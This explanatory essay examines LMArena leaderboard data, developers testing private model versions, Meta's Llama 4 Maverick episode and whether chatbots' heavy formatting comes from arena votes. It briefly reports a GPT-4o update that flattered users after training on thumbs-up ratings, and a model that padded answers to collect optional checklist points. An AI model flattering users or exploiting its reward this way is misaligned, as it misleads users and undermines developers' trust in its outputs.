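Large developers can collect much more arena data than the agents had. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, estimated that OpenAI's models had received 20.4 percent of the arena's data and Google's 19.2 percent. A company that runs its own model for the arena receives every prompt users send it, but fewer of the votes. Under its May 2025 policy, LMArena (2025) allows a company testing an unreleased model to receive a sample of up to 20 percent of them. A developer needs the votes to learn which answers voters prefer, because the prompts only show what they ask about.

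Singh and colleagues tested how much a model could gain from such data. Several of them worked at Cohere, an AI company that enters its own models in the arena. They trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter base model from Cohere's Command family, each on the same number of examples. Arena battles made up none of the examples for the first copy, 30 percent for the second and 70 percent for the third. The rest came from Cohere's collection of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks.

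The researchers then ran the three copies on Arena-Hard's 500 difficult arena prompts. GPT-4o judged each copy's answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B. The last column gives scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Share of arena data | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The rise from 23.5 to 49.9 percent equals about 205 points on the leaderboard's scale. The copy trained on 30 percent arena data achieved three quarters of that gain. Singh and colleagues call their result a conservative estimate because they did not tune the training or the data mixture.

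The experiment did not isolate the effect of style, because it changed both the subjects of the prompts and the style of the example answers. The researchers also describe no adjustment for length or markup. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, so votes could influence the result only through the choice of examples. The judge probably rewarded style to some extent, as another judge did when Feuer and colleagues studied this benchmark.

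Familiarity with the questions could also explain some of the gain. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3 percent of the prompts their company's models received in December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025. A model trained on one month's prompts has therefore already seen some of the next month's.

In its reply to the paper, LMArena objected that Arena-Hard is a fixed set of prompts without human votes, so the experiment does not reliably measure gains in the arena itself. Singh and colleagues had chosen the benchmark because its rankings correlated 98.6 percent with the arena's. But that correlation was measured across existing models, which mostly differ in overall ability, so a gain on Arena-Hard from one particular kind of training might not bring an equal gain with human voters. LMArena's objection is fair on this point, and testing the three copies in the arena would have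 answered it.

The paper's conclusion that the gains "do not translate to broader generalization" also goes further than the evidence. It is based on MMLU, which measures factual knowledge and whose scores barely depend on how well a model explains things. A chatbot could become much more useful in conversation while its MMLU score stayed the same. The results do show that a model can improve greatly on arena-style prompts without improving in general knowledge.

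### Choosing a version by its arena score

A developer can adapt to voters without training on votes. A company usually has several candidate versions of a model before release. It can enter them in the arena under false names and release the one that scores best. Singh and colleagues counted 27 such versions from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025, and found none from academic laboratories.

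Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, objected that this practice gives companies a strong incentive to game the rankings. LMArena had answered the paper by pointing out that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. Willison argued that this misses the problem, since a company can test dozens of versions and the public never learns how the unreleased ones scored.

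How much a company gains depends on why the versions' scores differ. If they differ only by luck, the gain is small and fades as new votes arrive after the release. After 3,000 votes in close battles, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points. The luckiest of 50 identical versions would then appear about 14 points better than it is, or somewhat less if many battles end in ties. LMArena's estimate of 11 points for the same number of versions and votes is therefore plausible.

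Singh and colleagues reported much larger gains from a simulation, in one place about 100 points for 10 versions and in another about 50 points for 20. LMArena replied that these numbers depend on how far apart the researchers assumed the versions to be, and it is right. The expected score of the best version is

$$\text{average score} + c_N \times s$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the versions' scores and $c_N$ grows slowly with the number of versions, from 1.5 for 10 versions to 2.0 for 27 and 2.2 for 50. A simulation can produce almost any gain if its author is free to choose $s$.

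Cohere's own entries provide some evidence about $s$. Singh and colleagues submitted the same small vision model twice under different names, and it received ratings of 1,069 and 1,052. LMArena pointed out that the confidence intervals overlap, and luck can easily explain a 17-point difference. The researchers also submitted two different candidates for a larger vision model, which received 1,097 and 1,059. The 38-point difference is a little over twice its standard error if the published ranges are 95 percent intervals, so voters probably did prefer one candidate. Nine other models ranked between the two on the leaderboard.

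Real differences like this one persist as new votes arrive. If a company's versions truly differed by a standard deviation of 20 points, the best of 27 would be about 40 points above their average, and further voting would confirm its lead. LMArena regards this as a benefit because the arena has helped the company find its best model. Whether users benefit depends on why that version scored highest. In the earlier example based on the arena's 2024 coefficients, writing twice as much as an opponent was worth about 43 points. A company that tests a terse version against a wordy one could therefore choose the wordy one mainly for its length, and the product would reflect voters' preference for longer answers without any training on votes.

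In response to the criticism, LMArena began marking a new model's score as provisional if the company had tested more than ten versions in parallel. The label stays until the released model has 2,000 fresh votes. The fresh votes correct for luck but don't affect selection for style. Using style control in the default ranking gives companies less reason to select for length and markdown, although they may still look at raw scores.

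Each test of a model version needs thousands of human votes, which limits how many versions a company can test. Automatic scoring might remove that limit. Arena introduced a ranking in July 2026 that uses reward models based on millions of its users' preferences, according to its *Product Changelog* (2026). If developers use such scores to choose between versions, any bias in the reward models will affect their choice. That could be worse than relying on voters, because some reward models have favored long answers more than people do.

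### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

The best-known case of tuning for an arena began on 5 April 2025, when Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a large model that anyone could download. In its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta advertised an arena score of 1417 but attributed it to an "experimental chat version", which was not the model it had released. The experimental version ranked second on the leaderboard, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

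Testers soon noticed that the model they could download behaved differently from the one in the arena. On 8 April, LMArena published more than 2,000 battles involving the experimental version, along with a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. In it, LMArena described the arena entry as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said that Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena also added the downloadable version to the arena.

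The published battles showed that the experimental version wrote longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoji, as The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported. The downloadable version lacked this expressive, emoji-filled manner, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. The two versions had very different ranks:

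| Version | Ranking | Rank in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental | Raw | 2 |
| Experimental | Style-controlled | 5 |
| Downloadable | Standard leaderboard | 32 |

The style-controlled rank is evidence that formatting alone does not explain the fall from second to 32nd place. If the two versions had differed only in length and markdown, style control should have moved the experimental one close to the downloadable one, but it moved it only three places. Style control may have removed too little of the effect of formatting, or the experimental version may have had other qualities that voters liked.

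Tone is an obvious possible explanation. When Arena added tone and emoji to its regression later that month, the experimental version was among the models that fell most noticeably in the ranking. But that analysis was observational, so the fall does not show how many votes the tone itself won. The experimental version may have been better at conversation, or it may have had an appealing habit that the analysis did not measure. The gap in ranks also exaggerates the difference between the versions, because many models had nearly the same score. The Decoder noted that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the same list.

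Meta's announcement mentioned that it had used another version, and a label on the tested model described it as optimised for conversation, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. But the announcement did not explain how the experimental version's training differed, so outsiders cannot tell whether Meta trained it on arena votes, used another source of preferences, or gave it different instructions. Meta tested 27 versions before the release, which suggests that selection played a part, but nobody outside the company knows how those versions differed.

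Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's work on generative AI, responded to wider complaints about Llama 4's uneven quality by saying that the services running the model needed several days to stabilise their software, and by denying that Meta had trained on benchmark test sets. Neither statement addresses LMArena's complaint that the version with the high score was different from the one people could download.

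LMArena promised to update its rules to prevent this confusion from recurring. Under its policy of 27 May 2025, it lists only models the public can use, whether by downloading them, through an API or in a widely available service. LMArena has described this as a long-standing principle, but the Maverick case showed that a company could interpret it loosely. A company may still tune a model to please voters, as long as the public can use the same model.

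## Do the assistants people use carry the arena's style?

Chatbots have a reputation for answering simple questions with headers and bullet points, a style that arena votes tend to reward. Attributing the style to those votes would require evidence that released models do format heavily, and separate evidence about where they learned to.

### How much do released models format?

Few researchers have published formatting counts for named models. Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, had twelve models write essays of about 1,000 words on everyday topics, then counted the headings, bullet points, numbered lists and bold phrases. Each model wrote ten essays, except Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote three. Freeburg gave the models no system prompt, so the counts reflect their default formatting.

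| Model | Release year | Markdown features per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 2024 | 6.03 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 5.38 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 2024 | 5.36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 1.91 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2024 | 1.47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2024 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2025 | 6.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2025 | 6.15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 0.85 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 0.96 |
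| GPT-5.4 | 2026 | 0.00 |

An essay with six features could have a title and several section headings, while a score near 1 could come from the title alone. OpenAI's models went from about six features with GPT-4.1 to none with GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.6 also scored far below Claude Sonnet 4, although Opus and Sonnet are different product lines. No trend is common to all developers, since one of Meta's models already used no markdown in 2024.

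Small differences in the table mean little. When Freeburg ran a compressed copy of Llama 3.1 8B on a local computer, its essays had 0.54 features per 1,000 words instead of 1.91. Most people would also write an essay in prose, so a model that writes plain essays may still format heavily in conversation. Zhang and colleagues found bold text in about 43 percent of answers from the chat version of Llama-3-8B, a close relative of Llama 3.1 8B.

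The French arena covers real conversations. *What Wins a Vote?* describes Mistral Large 2512, Mistral Small 2603 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as heavy formatters, and GPT-5.3, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as among the more concise models. The paper gives no counts for individual models, but the rating changes under style control are a good substitute because they closely follow average formatting. OpenAI has models at both extremes, including two released in the same year, gpt-oss-120b and o4-mini. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) also found clear differences between chatbots in their use of bold, headers and both kinds of list, but less variation in italics.

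Answers in the arena have become much longer. In the early battles that Zhang and colleagues counted, winning answers averaged 192 words. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a developers' report on training an open model, found that winning answers in a larger, later set of arena votes averaged 1,055 tokens, or roughly 790 words. The two sets also differ in their prompts and in how the researchers filtered them, but those differences are unlikely to explain a fourfold increase.

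Heavy formatting is common among released models but far from universal, and some newer models format less than their predecessors. If arena votes cause heavy formatting, their influence must be weak enough for a developer to override.

### Which developers say they train on arena votes?

NVIDIA has documented using arena votes to train several released models. For *Nemotron 3 Nano*, it trained a generative reward model, which is a language model that describes the strengths and weaknesses of two answers before scoring them. The training data combined HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences, with artificial safety examples and a "commercially-friendly" subset of the 140,000 conversations that LMArena released in 2025. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reused this mixture. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA trained the reward model on HelpSteer3, arena votes and newer human preferences.

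This shows that arena votes have been used in training models people can use, but not that the votes changed how those models format their answers. The reward model for Nano and Super began as Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, which probably had stylistic preferences before it trained on any votes.

NVIDIA also discouraged long answers directly when training Nano. It sampled 16 answers to each prompt and scored each one for quality from about 1 to 5. It then adjusted the scores so that the shortest answer gained half a point relative to the longest, and made a separate, equal adjustment for the length of the hidden reasoning. The shortest answer earned another half point if its quality was in the top fifth of the group. Verbosity fell by 30 percent during training, with no loss of accuracy. A developer can therefore train on arena votes and still produce a terser model, although this method doesn't discourage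 bold text or headers in answers of equal length.

Other developers chose different data. The Rufus-Air team considered arena conversations as a source of prompts but used HH-RLHF, a preference dataset from 2022, and took its scores from an existing open reward model. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a conversational model whose developers regularly collect their own human preferences and ratings on nine qualities of conversation. In 2025, Willison quoted a speaker for Meta who said that the company tries to follow what users of its products report and choose, because arenas often reflect requests that ordinary people rarely make. That year, Meta's specially tuned Llama 4 Maverick reached second place in the arena.

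OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to have said publicly whether they train their main assistants on arena votes. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of the arena's data, but they may not have trained on it. The arena's operators encourage such training, and LMSYS (2024) described its release of votes and a million prompts as support for "research and model improvement".

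### What do instructions to format less show?

Some developers now tell their assistants to use less formatting. Anthropic publishes the current and past system prompts of its Claude apps, as Willison notes in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026). The prompt for Claude Fable 5.0, reproduced in *What we can learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 system prompt* (2026), tells the model to use "the minimum formatting needed for clarity" and allows lists when users ask for them or when the content is complicated enough. *Evolution of Claude system prompts*, which compares successive versions, found that Anthropic had removed its detailed markdown rules but kept the guidance on lists and bullets.

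OpenAI made similar changes to ChatGPT's default model in May 2026, when it introduced GPT-5.5 Instant and promised to reduce the "verbosity and overformatting that can make responses too long" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reported that the model would also drop formatting that made casual advice feel cluttered. Just over three weeks later, OpenAI updated the model again and promised "fewer overly long or bullet-heavy responses" (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*, 2026), so the first version had apparently not solved the problem.

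Willison compares a system prompt to a warning sign, since each instruction may refer to something the model used to do. If so, Anthropic and OpenAI saw too much formatting in their own products. But an instruction can also be a precaution or a leftover from an earlier model. Claude Opus 4.6 used almost no markdown in Freeburg's essays, even without a system prompt.

These documents show that developers sometimes want less formatting than the average arena voter seems to reward. They don't show where the formatting habit came from, because Anthropic would write the same instruction whether Claude had learned to use bullet points from voters, example answers or web pages. None of the documents gives the arena's switch to style control as a reason for the change.

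Instructions also make it harder to judge a model's training from the formatting users see, because even a short instruction can hide a strong habit. When Freeburg told the twelve models to write only in prose and avoid markdown, eleven used none and Claude Haiku 3.5 used 0.9 features per 1,000 words. Claude's app uses Anthropic's system prompt, while developers who access the same model through the API write their own, so app users and developers may see quite different formatting.

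### Where else could the habit come from?

A model can learn markdown before any preference training, because developers train language models on large amounts of text from sites that use it, such as GitHub, Stack Overflow and Reddit. Freeburg found 28 markdown features in about 8,200 words from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, and only 5 in about 9,200 words from its chat version. Meta's later training seems to have reduced formatting in this case. The base version may still have learned some of its markdown from chatbots, because web text collected in recent years includes their answers.

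Example answers are another possible source. People wrote many of the early ones, and an annotator who follows a company's style guide can teach a model to use headers without anyone voting for them. Developers now also generate many examples with other models. NVIDIA produced training data for several Nemotron models with gpt-oss-120b, which uses heavy formatting in the French arena. Much of this data teaches mathematics, science or the use of software tools, but it may also pass on some of gpt-oss-120b's presentation. If OpenAI had trained gpt-oss-120b on arena votes, those votes could influence a Nemotron model that was never trained on any.

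Developers can also train a model to beat another model's answers. During chat training for *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA compared each answer from the model in training with a fixed answer from Google's Gemma 4. If the reward model favours length, this comparison rewards answers longer than Gemma's.

Answers can grow longer during training even when the reward doesn't depend on human taste or votes. The Rufus-Air team found that its model's visible answers lengthened while it was learning from examples, and again during reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, without becoming correspondingly more useful. The team then trained the model to follow instructions, using a checklist for each task. Answers became shorter when the checklist contained only requirements, but when the team added about ten optional points per task, the model wrote long, repetitive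 answers that covered as many of them as it could.

A developer who relies on an LLM judge that favors long answers could also produce a wordy assistant without using any arena data. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of LLM judges, found that when human annotators called a pair of answers a tie but a judge did not, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7 percent of the time, ranging from 53.6 percent in Yoruba to 79.4 percent in Spanish. GPT-4o mini's preference for longer answers was 11.3 points stronger than people's, while that of two small models was slightly weaker.

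Developers also hire people to compare answers, and did so before the arena opened. LMSYS (2023), announcing the arena's first release of 33,000 conversations with votes, cited an estimate that Meta had spent about $8 million on human preferences for Llama 2. The Rufus-Air team's measurements show that preferred answers are longer in such collections too:

| Source of preferences | Preferred answers, in tokens | Rejected answers, in tokens | Difference |
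|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 79 | 73 | 8% |
| HelpSteer3 | 439 | 373 | 18% |
| Arena votes | 1,055 | 624 | 69% |

The gap could be much larger in the arena even if its voters care no more about length. The arena pairs models with very different habits, so the two answers often differ greatly in length, and a preference has more chance to show. Either way, a reward model trained on arena data has a far stronger pattern to learn.

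Feedback inside a product can also change an assistant's manner. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI later explained that it had added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It believed this and other changes had together weakened the reward that had limited flattery. The update's problem was its tone rather than its use of markdown, but thumbs-up ratings could reward an attractive layout in the same way.

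Some developers and researchers want models to format more, or at least better. *MDEval* (2025) introduced a benchmark meant to help improve models' "Markdown Awareness", which the paper describes as important for readability in chat windows. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA trained one specialised model to follow various markdown instructions, then used it to teach the final model. Such training aims to give users the formatting they ask for, but it could also make markdown more common when they do not ask for it.

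These sources can reinforce each other. A model might learn headers from the web, use them more after training on another chatbot's answers, and keep them because a judge scores answers with headers higher. It may then be impossible to trace the habit to a single source, but a developer can still measure how much arena votes add to it.

### How could a developer measure the votes' effect?

A developer could take one model just before preference training and finish it in three ways:

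| Version | Labels for the arena's pairs of answers |
|---|---|
| Without votes | Choices from another source, such as trained annotators |
| With votes | The original arena votes |
| With adjusted votes | The original votes, with the average effect of style removed |

All three versions should train on the same prompts and pairs of answers, for the same number of steps and with the same drift penalty. Leaving out the arena's conversations would change the subjects and example answers as well as the preferences. Singh and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment had this problem.

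The third version could borrow the method of style control. While training the reward model, the developer would add the style terms from the arena's regression:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2 + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k)}}$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the reward model's scores, and the style coefficients $\gamma_k$ stay fixed during training. Afterwards the developer would drop the style terms and use only the scores. Park and colleagues applied the same idea to length in DPO.

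Suppose one answer leads another by one standard deviation on all four of the arena's 2024 style features. Even if the reward model scores both answers equally, the more formatted one has a 58 percent predicted chance of winning. A vote for it changes the scores in proportion to the remaining 0.42, while a vote for the plainer answer changes them in the opposite direction in proportion to 0.58. If the more formatted answer does win 58 percent of such battles, the two effects cancel, because 0.58 × 0.42 equals 0.42 × 0.58. Training would not teach the reward model to favour formatting on average, but the model could still learn from votes that depended on content.

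The developer would next train a policy against each reward model and count the formatting in its answers to a new set of ordinary requests. Suppose bold text appeared in 40 percent of answers without the arena's votes, 60 percent with them and 43 percent with adjusted votes. The votes would have added 20 percentage points compared with the annotators' choices, and the adjustment would have removed 17 of those points. If the third figure were 58 percent instead, most of the increase would come from something the style coefficients do not capture.

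The annotators may like formatting too, in which case the first comparison shows only how much more the arena's voters like it. The adjustment could also remove some real quality, as style control can. With 1,000 requests, a share near 50 percent has a standard error of about 1.6 points, but two training runs on identical data can differ by more than that, so the developer should train each version several times. The developer should also test each version with and without the product's system prompt.

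Even this experiment would miss some of the arena's influence. The starting model may already have been trained on answers from chatbots that other companies tuned to please voters. A company may also use the arena only to choose which version to release. Measuring that effect requires counts from the versions it rejected.

No developer appears to have published a comparison like this for an assistant that people use. Huang and colleagues' experiment used real votes but had no control group. NVIDIA has described much of the training such a test would need but does not appear to have reported a version without arena votes. Outside researchers could try a smaller test, because both HelpSteer3 and LMArena's 140,000 conversations are public.
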